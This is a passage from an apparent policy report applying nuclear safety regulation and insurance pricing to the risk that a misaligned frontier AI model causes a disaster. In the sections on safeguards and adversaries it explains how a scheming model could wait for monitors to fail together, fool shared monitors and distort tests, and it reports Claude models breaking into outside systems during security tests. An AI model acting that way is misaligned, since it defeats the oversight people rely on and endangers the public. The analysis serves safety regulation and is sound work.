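Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in a moderate estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but they argue that the true risk can't be much lower than an estimate already close to zero. They also argue that even a 90% chance that their own paper is wrong would make little difference to their conclusion. They had revised a claim of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁶, and a 10% chance that the revision is right still gives a risk of about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the original claim.

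Ord and colleagues argue that the method would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. An AI developer cannot use this defence, because a misaligned model could plausibly cause a disaster that would not happen if it stayed unreleased.

### Evidence for a risk of 1 in 100,000

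The worst-case calculation requires a 370-year clean record, so experience in service cannot support a figure this low. ONR expects a safety case to rest on independent and diverse arguments, so that it does not depend too heavily on any one of them. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of whether the Large Hadron Collider could make dangerous black holes for doing this. The study argued that such black holes would decay at once, that if they were stable instead they would probably keep their electric charge, and that if they were also neutral they would either consume the Earth too slowly to matter or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

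A developer could argue that its model is probably aligned, that monitoring would stop the model if it were misaligned, and that it could not reach anything dangerous if monitoring failed. Suppose a misaligned model would certainly cause the event unless something stopped it, and two independent safeguards each had a 4.5% chance of failing to do so. With a 1% credence in misalignment, the risk over two years would be

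0.01 × 0.045 × 0.045 ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵

which is the limit. A developer could gather evidence for the 4.5%. If a red team, meaning people who play the attacker, failed to beat a safeguard in 65 independent trials, that would support a failure rate below 4.5% with 95% confidence. The trials would have to be realistic and the red team at least as capable as the model. The two safeguards would also have to fail independently, which is doubtful if both are monitors that the same trick could fool. A monitor combined with a physical barrier is a better pair.

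Ord and colleagues also recommend checking whether a risk estimate correctly predicts smaller accidents. For the fuel tanks, inspectors expect 500 minor releases for every catastrophic failure. If a developer expected the same ratio, a disaster frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year would imply a minor incident about once in 200 years. Two such incidents in the first year would be strong evidence against the estimate. A year without any would be much weaker evidence for it, because a misaligned model might be waiting to act.

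These methods work only for dangers that somebody has thought of. In medicine, people usually know what might go wrong and where to look for it, but *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that this is not true of frontier AI, where there may be relevant events that nobody has thought of yet. Restricting what a model can reach gives some protection even against unforeseen dangers.

In the 2026 draft of its principles, ONR asks operators to show that the most severe reactor accidents are physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. An AI developer could perhaps show that a severe accident is physically impossible for a model on an isolated computer whose only output is a number that people check. The developer could not show this for a general-purpose assistant with internet access, and so would need strong evidence that such an accident is extremely unlikely.

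### Whether a model counts as an adversary

ONR uses its numerical framework for accidents but not for security. It reasons that a security threat comes from an "intelligent adversary" whose planned actions are "not amenable to numerical risk estimation" in the way that many accidents are. Inspectors instead consider the government's current threat assessment, how attractive and vulnerable each target is, what material it holds and how much harm an attack could do. ONR was writing about human attackers, but a scheming model would also plan its actions.

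*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, supports treating a misaligned model as an adversary. It argues that a model with privileged access and the ability to act against its organisation's wishes can pose an insider risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human employee. An insider learns where the defences are weak, which undermines the usual calculation for independent safeguards. If a system has three safeguards and each is independently out of action 1% of the time, all three are down for one millionth of the time, or about 32 seconds a year. A random fault is very unlikely to occur in those seconds, but a model that can see the state of the safeguards can wait for them, and software can do a lot in that time.

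Analysts assign probabilities to the actions of intelligent opponents. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) describe a method in which the defender considers the problem from the opponent's side. The defender rarely knows the opponent's aims, beliefs or resources, but can put a probability distribution on each. *Insider threat modeling* (2019) applies the method to people inside an organisation. The analyst draws possible aims and beliefs at random, finds the insider's best action for each draw, and counts how often each action occurs. The defender then chooses the best defence against the possible actions, weighted by how often each occurred.

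An analyst might draw 10,000 sets of aims that the invented model could have if it were misaligned, and find that causing the disaster was its best course under 1,000 of them. That would give the 10%. If better monitoring reduced the count to 200, the chance would fall to 2%. Unlike a fixed failure rate, this calculation allows for an opponent that responds to the defences. Its weakness is that analysts have to choose the distributions. Banks and colleagues note that the results of similar game-theory analyses are often sensitive to such judgements, and analysts know much less about the aims a misaligned model might have than about those of thieves.

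A model is also easier to measure than a spy, because a developer can copy it, put it in the same situation thousands of times and record what it does. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* recommends that the US Department of War and Department of Homeland Security set acceptable failure rates for scheming tests in advance, and withhold a follow-on production contract from a developer whose model exceeds them. And many misaligned models might not plan at all. For example, the Claude models that broke into outside systems during security tests were reckless, but Anthropic found no evidence that they tried to conceal what they did.

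Abandoning numbers would also create a problem, because qualitative regulation could easily amount to accepting the developer's opinion. ONR's security inspectors can rely on a government assessment of who might attack, based on intelligence about real groups, but no comparable assessment exists for the aims of AI models.

The adversary objection applies mainly to the 10%, because that figure concerns what a misaligned model would do, and such a model is an adversary. Training has already settled whether the model is misaligned, so a probability is a natural way to express uncertainty about that, although a scheming model could distort the tests used to estimate it. A regulator could keep a numerical probability of misalignment, assume that a misaligned model is hostile and patient, and examine what it could reach.

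The regulator could also use the numerical limit only as a ground for refusing permission. If the developer's own estimate is 50 times the limit, the regulator can refuse, because the possibility that the model is an adversary is no reason to think the estimate is too high. If the estimate is below the limit, the regulator should still want evidence that the safeguards would work against an adversary.

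### The incentive to report a low number

A developer that must stay below a limit benefits from a low estimate, and Koessler and colleagues warn that it can exploit the uncertainty to reach one that still looks plausible. It can do this without lying. If the developer of the invented model left the third assessor off the panel, the mean would fall from 3.7% to 0.5%. If it also switched to the geometric mean, the figure would be 0.1%, one thirty-seventh of the original, although no assessor would have changed their estimate. People would soon notice if weather forecasters did this, because they could check the forecasts against the weather, but an underestimate of the risk of a rare disaster may never come to light, or may do so only when people die.

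Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check companies' estimates or require more assessors, including outsiders. A regulator may also have to make its own estimate. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report was an outside check, but an assessor who could test the model and its safeguards directly would depend less on what the developer chose to write down. Ord and colleagues also propose that one team try to estimate the risk objectively and another try to show that the danger is real.

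Koessler and colleagues also suggest splitting the estimate between people who each see only one part. For a biological attack, different assessors might judge the chances of conceiving, obtaining and releasing a weapon, so none of them could easily steer the total towards the limit. For misalignment, one group could estimate the credence and another the chance of harm, but somebody would have to check whether the two figures are correlated before multiplying them.

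The model is another source of bias if the developer uses it to write the model's safety case. Under ONR's draft principles, the owner of a safety case should oversee any part that AI generated and tell readers where AI substantially influenced the content or analysis. Disclosure is not enough for a model that might be misaligned. The developer should not use the model in any judgement about the model's safety unless people or unrelated systems can check every step.

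Publishing the whole range of estimates would make a selective average easier to spot. The developer should name the assessors and choose the averaging method before it knows the figures, then publish each estimate with its reasons. Readers who prefer the median could calculate it themselves. Assessors might be more reluctant to give high figures under their own names, so the regulator could keep the names confidential and publish only the estimates.

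None of this decides what should happen if the evidence cannot show whether 0.01% or 10% is nearer the truth. Britain's ALARP duty puts the burden of proof on the operator. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could not obtain permission by pointing out that nobody had shown its model to be dangerous. But developers might never be able to prove alignment, and the rule would then become a ban that no legislature had voted for.

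A developer could still comply by limiting the harm. With a mean credence of 3.7%, the model would meet the limit if a misaligned version had at most a 0.055% chance of causing the event in two years. If further research gave the third assessor good reason to lower their credence from 10% to 1%, the mean would fall to 0.67% and the permitted chance of harm would rise to 0.3%. The developer could then give the model more access and still comply, which would give it a reason to pay for the research.

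## Deciding how much further risk reduction is required

A developer whose model is within a risk limit may still have to make it safer, because Britain's ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") duty requires employers to reduce even tolerable risks unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. The duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which covers every employer in Great Britain and protects the public as well as staff. A court would have to decide how far the Act covers harm done by an AI model, but a regulator in any country could adopt the same test.

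### The test and its origin

The "reasonably practicable" test comes from coal mining law. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board [1949] 1 All ER 743 (CA)* (2017), a summary of the leading case, an owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that avoiding the breach was not reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith said the owner had to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and was excused if the sacrifice was grossly out of proportion to the risk. An owner therefore does not have to take every physically possible precaution, but has to justify leaving any out.

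ONR simplifies the test to two questions: what more could the operator do, and why should the operator not do it? For a novel or complex hazard, ONR expects the operator to list all the options, including partial measures and combinations, then start with the safest and choose the safest one that is reasonably practicable. ONR prefers eliminating a hazard over reducing it, and reducing it over controlling it. For example, keeping an AI model off a power grid's control systems eliminates one route to disaster, while monitoring what the model does there only controls that route.

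The sacrifice can include lost profit, but ONR does not consider whether the operator can afford the measure, so a start-up would have to meet the same standard as a large company.

No court has ruled how far a measure's costs must exceed its benefits to be grossly disproportionate. John Locke, a former head of HSE, suggested ratios at the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s. For workers, costs could be up to three times the benefits before a measure became unreasonable. For the public, the ratio was about two when the risk was low and about ten when it was high. HSE still lists these as rules of thumb, but it has no formula and judges each case separately.

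The gross disproportion test may change. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health safety risk*, a law firm's commentary, quotes a judgment in *Baker v Quantum* that called the test "an unjustified gloss" on the wording of the statute. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent report for ministers, found the case law inconsistent and proposed asking only what is proportionate. In March 2026 the UK government chose instead to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation for the nuclear industry, and aimed to finish by the end of the year. By late September, Wangmo reported, only 10 of the taskforce's 47 recommendations had progressed significantly. An assessor should therefore treat the factor of ten as an assumption and also show the result without it.

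### What halving the credence is worth

A measure that cuts the credence in misalignment from 1% to 0.5% lowers the invented model's chance of causing the event from 0.1% to 0.05%. This reduces expected deaths by 0.5 and expected loss by $50 million.

To add the two together, the assessor needs a money value for preventing a death. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, now withdrawn, dealt with major accidents at chemical sites and used a 2008 value of £1.65 million, or roughly $2 million. Officials raise the value as incomes grow, so a current one would be higher. The difference hardly affects the result here, because preventing half a death adds $1 million to the benefit at the old value and would add only $5 million at $10 million per death.

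At the old value, the measure is worth $51 million. With a disproportion factor of ten, the developer would have to adopt it at any cost up to about $510 million, so a cost of $500 million is not grossly disproportionate. With a factor of two, the limit would be about $100 million.

The assessor does not need an annual figure for this calculation, because the cost and the risk cover the same two-year deployment. Dividing both by two would leave their ratio at 9.8. The assessor also does not need to know whether a misaligned model would act in its first month or its second year, except to make a small adjustment for discounting (HSE's guidance discounts costs at 3.5% a year and health benefits at an effective 1.5%).

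However, the costs and benefits must cover the same activity. A $2 billion research programme that halved the credence in misalignment for one release would cost 39 times its benefit. If it did the same for six similar releases, it would cost 6.5 times its benefit, and the developer would have to pay for it. The choice of factor also depends on the level of risk, and an assessor may need an annual figure to decide whether a risk is high or low.

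#### Whether the $100 billion counts

About 98% of the benefit comes from avoiding financial loss, so the result depends heavily on how the regulator treats that loss. ONR accepts clean-up costs and other socio-economic harm as part of the risk when an accident affects people outside the site. But the factor of ten reflects a preference for protecting people, and a regulator might not want to apply it to buildings and lost business.

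| What the regulator counts | Highest cost that is not grossly disproportionate |
|---|---|
| Deaths only, with a factor of ten | $10 million |
| Deaths with a factor of ten, financial loss at face value | $60 million |
| Deaths and financial loss, both with a factor of ten | $510 million |

The middle row seems the easiest to defend, since money can compensate the owner of a ruined factory but not someone who has died. A regulator that wants the stricter result in the bottom row should say so in advance, because a developer could otherwise argue for the top row and spend one-fiftieth as much.

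The developer's own losses need separate treatment. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* subtracts an operator's savings from the cost of a measure instead of adding them to its benefit. If the developer would bear a tenth of the $100 billion, halving the risk saves it $5 million. A $500 million measure then has a net cost of $495 million and a benefit to others of $46 million. The ratio of cost to benefit rises from 9.8 to 10.8, so the developer could reject the measure.

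### Delay and the other options

Delaying a release is a safety measure like any other, and its main cost is lost profit. The table gives invented costs for four options, counting both deaths and financial loss. The six-month delay would allow time for tests that catch half of all misaligned models. The restriction would keep the model away from industrial control systems and cut the chance that a misaligned model causes the event from 10% to 2%. The extra monitoring would halve that chance.

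| Option on its own | Cost | Expected harm removed | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never release the model | $3 billion | $102 million | 29 |
| Delay for more tests | $400 million | $51 million | 7.8 |
| Restrict access | $300 million | $82 million | 3.7 |
| Add monitoring | $40 million | $51 million | 0.8 |

The developer starts with the safest option, cancelling the release, and can reject it because it costs 29 times its benefit. The next safest option is to adopt the other three measures together. If their effects are independent, they remove 95% of the risk for $740 million, which is 7.6 times the benefit, so the package as a whole passes.

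The developer should then check each part of the package. Dropping the delay would save $400 million and add only $5 million of expected harm, because the other two measures have already removed most of the risk. The ratio of savings to added harm is 78, so the developer may drop the delay. Dropping the restriction as well would save $300 million and add $41 million of harm, and dropping the monitoring would save $40 million and add $10 million. Both ratios are below ten, so the developer should keep these two measures.

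A delay that looked compulsory when considered alone is therefore unnecessary once the developer has adopted cheaper measures. But this holds only if the restriction and the monitoring work as claimed. If a misaligned model could evade both, the delay would again remove $51 million of expected harm, and the developer would have dropped the only measure that lowers the probability that the model is misaligned.

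The developer has now satisfied ALARP, but the model still has a 0.01% chance of causing the event over two years. That averages 5 in 100,000 per year, five times the British limit for 1,000 deaths. ONR does not accept cost-benefit analysis as a justification for an intolerable risk, and HSE, in guidance it has since withdrawn, expected action on such risks almost regardless of cost. A regulator following them would either refuse the release or require further measures on top of the delay, since the delay alone would only reduce the risk to 2.5 times the limit.

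A developer can easily overstate the cost of a delay. When a safety improvement lengthens a power station's planned shutdown, ONR's guide counts only the extra days of shutdown. Similarly, if most customers would wait six months for the model, the developer would receive their payments later and lose only a little of that income.

Waiting can also create risk. In November 2025 the UK government told the nuclear industry to treat time as "a clear risk factor in its own right". If a developer would keep an older, less safe model in service during the delay, the comparison should include the harm from that model. It should leave out the risk that a rival will release something worse, because ONR excludes risks outside the operator's control. The regulator can consider that risk when deciding what to permit, but the developer cannot use it to justify skipping a safety measure.

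### A hazard without established good practice

Most operators follow relevant good practice instead of doing this arithmetic. Good practice means controls that normally reduce a familiar risk far enough, and ONR accepts it if it fits the circumstances. For novel or high-risk activities, it is only the starting point for a fuller argument. HSE suggests cost-benefit analysis where established practice is missing or out of date, but does not accept it as the whole argument.

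Frontier AI has little established practice to start from. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) observe that it lacks the well-established rules and standards from which developers in other industries can derive their safety requirements. ONR gives the most weight to officially approved codes, then to regulators' guidance, then to industry standards, and the least to unwritten industry habits. If an AI regulator had to rely mainly on habits, developers could keep the standard low by all doing little to reduce risk.

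Borrowing a safeguard from a different system can also go wrong. The taskforce describes how nuclear inspectors assessed a Japanese reactor design with its spent fuel pool high in the building. The inspectors cited a 30-centimetre limit on lifting at Sizewell B as good practice, despite fundamental differences between the designs. One proposed remedy needed a ramp structure 230 metres long. The inspectors accepted the original design after considerable time and expense. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by turning one developer's safeguards into a checklist and applying it to a model that works differently.

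The list of options also shrinks as development proceeds. Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases that concentrate on whether a finished model is safe to deploy, because engineers in other industries make systems safe through decisions taken from the start. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might cost $20 million before training but $500 million afterwards, if the developer had to retrain the model. A developer that waited could argue that the cost of filtering had become grossly disproportionate. A regulator can prevent this by requiring the list of options before training begins.

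There is no accident record, so the estimated benefit of each measure is as uncertain as the credence used to calculate it. HSE recommends a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the calculation with different inputs, particularly when an operator wants to show that a measure is not worthwhile. If plausible credences range from 0.01% to 10%, the most a developer must spend to halve the credence ranges from $5 million to $5 billion. The developer bears the burden of proof, so it should not be able to reject a $500 million measure by relying on the lowest estimate.

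### When different people pay and benefit

A total of costs and benefits does not show who gains and who loses. The developer and its shareholders would keep the profit from an early release, while the 1,000 people who might die could be strangers who never used the model. The factor of ten gives those at risk some protection, but it protects them least from the most profitable models, because lost profit counts as a sacrifice. If the invented model earned ten times as much, the six-month delay would cost $4 billion, or 78 times its benefit, and the developer could reject it even without any other safeguards, although the danger to the public would be the same. A limit on the risk does not loosen when profits rise.

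Users also lose benefits when a developer delays a useful model. The taskforce notes that ALARP does not explicitly include wider benefits to society, although regulators have sometimes interpreted "trouble" to include them when deciding whether a nuclear plant should keep running. It wants the law to take into account whether a safety measure would prevent a desirable activity. The UK government also plans to let ONR consider national security, climate and economic growth.

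There is a good case for counting such benefits for AI, but not with the same factor. Suppose that, without the six-month delay, the invented model would help doctors save three lives in that time. The delay prevents only 0.5 expected deaths from misalignment, so it would lead to more deaths than it prevents. It would still be justified under a factor of ten, because three deaths are only six times 0.5. But the factor was meant for comparing money with lives, and it makes no sense for comparing lives with lives. The developer should have to produce evidence for the three lives, since it has a strong incentive to exaggerate them.

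### When the harm could be extinction

Feakins and colleagues write that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity in a risk assessment "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that the ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) principle eases this problem, because a developer might choose to deploy a system once the cost of reducing the risk further was grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

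The suggestion does not work if taken literally, because if extinction is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is worth an infinite amount and no finite cost can be disproportionate to it. The developer would have to adopt every measure that reduced the risk at all, including never releasing the model. Expected harm also could not be used to measure progress, because it would still be infinite if the chance of extinction fell from one in a million to one in a billion.

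A finite value makes the comparison possible, but extinction still outweighs almost everything else. At $2 million each, the lives of 8.3 billion people come to about $17 quadrillion, more than 100 times the world's annual output. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would be worth $17 billion, and a developer applying a factor of ten would have to spend up to $170 billion to achieve it. In the example, never releasing the model costs $3 billion, so the developer could reject that option only if the model's chance of causing extinction were below about 1 in 55 million. Counting the 10¹⁷ future people in Kent's argument about the collider would lower the threshold to about 1 in 670 trillion, and no test of a model could show that its risk is below either threshold.

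The legal test of ALARP is mainly a qualitative judgement, as ONR also holds, and does not require anyone to multiply by infinity. Feakins and colleagues could make this point in reply, but it does not explain why a developer may stop at one level of extinction risk and not another. Relying on that judgement would let the developer stop when the remaining measures seemed too expensive, and the people exposed to the risk would have no say.

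ALARP can still help a developer choose between measures to prevent extinction, because that comparison does not depend on how bad extinction is. If one measure lowers the probability by two in a million for $100 million, and another lowers it by one in a million for the same price, the first is better. Deciding whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model requires a limit or a prohibition, which a government would have to set.

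## Putting the risk in terms an insurer can use

A regulator decides whether a developer may take a risk, while an insurer decides what to charge for sharing it. Both can start from the same average risk, which is 5 × 10⁻⁴ per year for the invented model.

### The insurer's measures

The simplest measure is the annual expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability in a year. The model's only possible loss is $100 billion, so its annual expected loss is $50 million. If the developer buys a policy that pays at most $1 billion, the expected payout is $0.5 million a year. Insurers call this expected payout the pure premium, because it covers expected claims but not expenses, capital or profit.

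An insurer also wants to know the chance that losses in a year will exceed a given amount. A graph of that chance against the amount is the financial equivalent of an F-N curve. The return period is one divided by that chance. For any amount below $100 billion, the chance in the model is 0.05%, so the return period is 2,000 years.

Finally, the insurer needs enough money to survive a bad year. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reserves, which pay the claims an insurer expects, from risk capital, which absorbs larger losses. Regulators set a minimum for risk capital. The EU's Solvency II rules base it on a 1-in-200-year loss, the amount that the insurer's losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding within one year.

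| Measure | Whole loss | Policy that pays at most $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Annual expected loss | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| Return period of the event | 2,000 years | 2,000 years |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $0 | $0 |
| Average loss in the worst 0.5% of years | $10 billion | $100 million |

The third row is zero because the event has less than a 0.5% chance of happening in a year. On its own, the policy would add nothing to the capital that a 1-in-200 rule requires, although it could cost the insurer $1 billion. The loss would appear in this measure only if the credence in misalignment were at least 10%, ten times the assessor's figure. The last row is the average loss across the worst years rather than the loss at which they begin, so it includes the event.

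Adding policies can sharply raise an insurer's 1-in-200-year loss. Suppose an insurer sells a $1 billion policy to each of two developers, and each developer has six models like the invented one in service. If the models' dispositions are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 0.6%. This is above the 0.5% threshold for a 1-in-200-year loss, so the measure jumps from zero to $1 billion. If all twelve models share one disposition, the chance is only 0.47% and the measure returns to zero. Yet the insurer is worse off in the second case, because both policies are more likely to pay out in the same year.

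### Why "once in 2,000 years" is misleading

A return period of 2,000 years reasonably describes a rare flood, which could happen in any year. It doesn't describe the invented model, which has either no risk of this kind or a risk of about 5% a year, a return period of 20 years. If the insurer learned that the model was misaligned, the 1-in-200-year loss on its policy would jump from zero to the full $1 billion.

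The phrase also wrongly suggests that the insurer has a long time to collect the money. The model will be in service for two years, but at $0.5 million a year the insurer would need 2,000 years of premiums to pay one full claim. Flood insurers solve this problem by covering many properties on different rivers. An insurer could likewise cover 2,000 separately trained models with unrelated dispositions, and would then expect about one disaster a year.

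It would be more accurate to tell an insurer that there is a 1% chance that the model carries a 1-in-20-year risk than to call it a 1-in-2,000-year risk. The pure premium is the same, but the insurer can see from the first description that better evidence about the model might change the premium by a factor of 100.

### Why the premium would exceed the expected loss

The three assessors in the earlier example put the credence in misalignment at 0.01%, 1% and 10%, which gives pure premiums of $5,000, $500,000 and $5 million for the $1 billion policy. The mean credence of 3.7% gives about $1.8 million, so averaging the assessors' estimates already more than triples the premium based on the middle one. An insurer would probably add a further margin, because if the highest estimate is right for this model, it may be right for other models that the insurer covers. Developers also know more about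 their models than the insurer does, and those with the most worrying test results have the most reason to buy cover at an average price. Insurers call this adverse selection.

Insurers have priced serious risks with little data before. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that by the 1970s nuclear insurers estimated that serious incidents happen about once in 400 reactor-years. This turned out to be the right order of magnitude, while the latest government estimate at the time was once in 20,000. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, also argues that data are easier to get for AI than they were for reactors, because testers can attack a live AI system cheaply.

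The nuclear example is encouraging, but experience could soon correct a bad estimate there because a fleet of 40 reactors accumulates 400 reactor-years in a decade. A similar check on a 1% credence that a training method produces a misaligned model would require hundreds of separately trained models. Trout also expects AI risk to involve less adaptation by intelligent opponents than cyber risk does, at least where AI systems are not scheming against their creators, an exception that matters for misalignment.

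#### One model, many claims

Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. To see how this affects the price, suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a $1 million limit, and every policyholder has a 0.05% chance of a full claim in a year. The expected payout is $0.5 million, the same as for the single large policy.

If the claims are independent, the 1-in-200-year loss is three claims, or $3 million. If all the policyholders run copies of the invented model and a disaster would affect all of them, there will be either no claims or 1,000. A cautious insurer would then want access to the full $1 billion, even though the 1-in-200-year loss is again zero. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital would cost $50 million a year, or 100 times the expected payout. The capital for independent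 claims would cost $150,000 a year.

A large insurer would not set aside $1 billion for these policies alone, because the same capital could also back its hurricane and fire cover. Its price would therefore fall between the two extremes. But an AI disaster might also cause fires, power cuts and losses on the insurer's investments, which would reduce the benefit of sharing capital.

#### More than the market can pay

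Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could absorb catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, though with some strain. As a rule of thumb, they call losses above $50 billion "societal-scale" and consider them all but uninsurable by ordinary private markets. The invented event costs $100 billion. A $1 billion policy would cover 1% of that, and existing AI-specific policies, with limits of up to $50 million, would cover at most 0.05%.

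The premium for a capped policy is therefore a poor guide to the whole risk. A developer that paid the pure premium of $0.5 million would transfer 1% of the $50 million annual expected loss. The developer would bear the rest until it could no longer pay, and any remaining losses would fall on victims, their insurers and taxpayers.

### What a one-year policy leaves uncovered

An insurer that sells cover for one year can change the price when new evidence arrives. The table shows the pure premium for the $1 billion policy in each year, assuming that the first year passes without the event and that the insurer knows how a misaligned model would behave.

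| Behaviour if misaligned | First-year pure premium | Second-year pure premium |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at a steady, low rate | $0.51 million | $0.49 million |
| Acts quickly | $8.6 million | $1.2 million |
| Waits a year, then has a 10% chance of acting | $0 | $1 million |

Since the insurer won't know which row applies, it should not offer a large discount for a quiet first year.

Evidence of misalignment would affect the price much more. If tests in the tenth month showed that the model was misaligned, the pure premium for the second year would rise from about $0.5 million to more than $50 million under the steady assumption. The insurer could also refuse to renew. That would protect the insurer, but the developer would lose its cover just when it learned that it needed cover, and people would remain exposed if copies of the model were still running. A two-year policy would have kept the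 developer covered, but the insurer would have had to bear the higher risk.

Insurance may also fail to cover harm that appears years after a model causes it. Many liability policies pay only for claims made while the policy is in force. If a misaligned model inserted a security flaw into other companies' software in 2027 and someone exploited it in 2030, the 2027 policy might not pay, and by 2030 insurers might exclude such claims.

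The insurer also has to know what it is covering during the year. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so it grows eightfold over a one-year policy. If the policy covers one named version of a model, the developer needs new cover for each release. If it covers all the invented developer's releases, with six models in service at a time, the pure premium is about $3 million.

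Lawyers could also argue about how many disasters had happened. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. If copies of one misaligned model caused damage in ten countries over several weeks, an insurer with a $1 billion limit per event might owe $1 billion or $10 billion. Trout and colleagues suggest that policies specify in advance what makes losses related. For a misaligned model, the contract could treat all losses from one disposition as a single event, which would limit what the insurer owes but leave more of the damage uncovered.

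### The market in 2026

Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was "silent", meaning it came from ordinary policies, such as cyber or general liability cover, whose wording neither included nor excluded AI. Insurers had not charged for this risk and often could not tell how much of it they had.

Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own, and US regulators had approved over 80% of such forms by the time Trout and colleagues wrote. Exclusions make an insurer's exposure clearer, but policyholders must bear the excluded losses themselves.

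*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that insurers were sorting AI risks by type. Some offered cover for false statements by chatbots, for example, or for models whose performance declines. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it does not show how a particular claim would turn out. The paper considers only one threat a new kind of insurance problem, the dependence of many firms on a few models.

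Leung and colleagues also list six conditions that make a risk insurable. The risk from the invented model fails at least three: nobody can assess its probability well, losses from the model's copies are not independent, and the largest loss is far more than an insurer could pay. It might meet the condition that losses be accidental, since the developer doesn't intend the disaster even if the model does.

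Trout and colleagues recommend that, for now, insurers exclude losses that start in a supplier's model from the policies they sell to firms using it. This would remove almost all of the risk of a misaligned disposition from those policies. The exclusion would be hard to apply, because an insurer would need detailed records to show that the fault lay in the model and not in the customer's setup.

Developers have had trouble buying enough cover as well. EconoFact cites a 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for potential lawsuits. Semafor compares the shortage to the early market for cyber insurance, where insurers suffered large losses in the 2010s before they raised prices, narrowed cover and improved their models. That precedent is more useful for frequent, moderate losses than for a disaster that might happen once or never.

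#### Anthropic's warning to investors

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a further warning that one insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident.

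Companies list possible dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. It is better evidence about insurance, because a company of Anthropic's size has to negotiate with insurers, and it agrees with Trout and colleagues' estimates of market capacity. To price the danger, an insurer would still need its probability over a stated period, which EconoTimes' account of the warning does not include.

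Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, adds that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses, and that its insurance did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. A developer that makes unlimited promises but can buy only limited insurance bears the largest losses itself. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, so a company of that size could not pay for a $100 billion disaster out of a year's revenue.

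### Learning from terrorism insurance

Insurers also withdrew from terrorism cover after the attacks of September 2001, which cost them $32.5 billion by Trout's figures. Banks often require borrowers to have such cover, so construction projects and flights stopped until the US government intervened. Under a 2002 law, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold.

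*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying one part of the US terrorism insurance programme for AI, the annual data call. Each year the US Treasury describes an imaginary attack and requires insurers to estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

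A similar exercise for the invented model would help insurers estimate how much of the $100 billion loss their existing policies would cover, including policies that do not mention AI. But the exercise, as Carpenter and colleagues describe it, measures the cost of a disaster that the scenario assumes has happened. It would not supply the 1% or the 10%, so insurers could not calculate a premium from it.

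Carpenter and colleagues suggest that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to implausible disasters. To do this, insurers would have to estimate likelihood as well as cost. *Dark Speculation*, which Carpenter also co-wrote, includes that step and recommends that the people who invent the scenarios work independently of those who estimate the probabilities and damage. For a one-year policy, underwriters would need the probability of the scenario over the next 12 months. For misalignment, it would be better to ask them separately for their credence that the model is misaligned and for the chance of harm that year if it is, since new evidence could change one without the other.

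The authors concede that AI disasters might be larger and harder to foresee than most terrorist attacks, and that one might set off others. But they point out that insurers already study some of the same damage from other causes, and that in 2001 many people thought terrorism was uninsurable too. Both are good reasons to try the exercise. But terrorism insurance recovered with a government guarantee behind it, so its recovery does not show that better estimates alone would be enough to make AI risk insurable.

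### Government backstops

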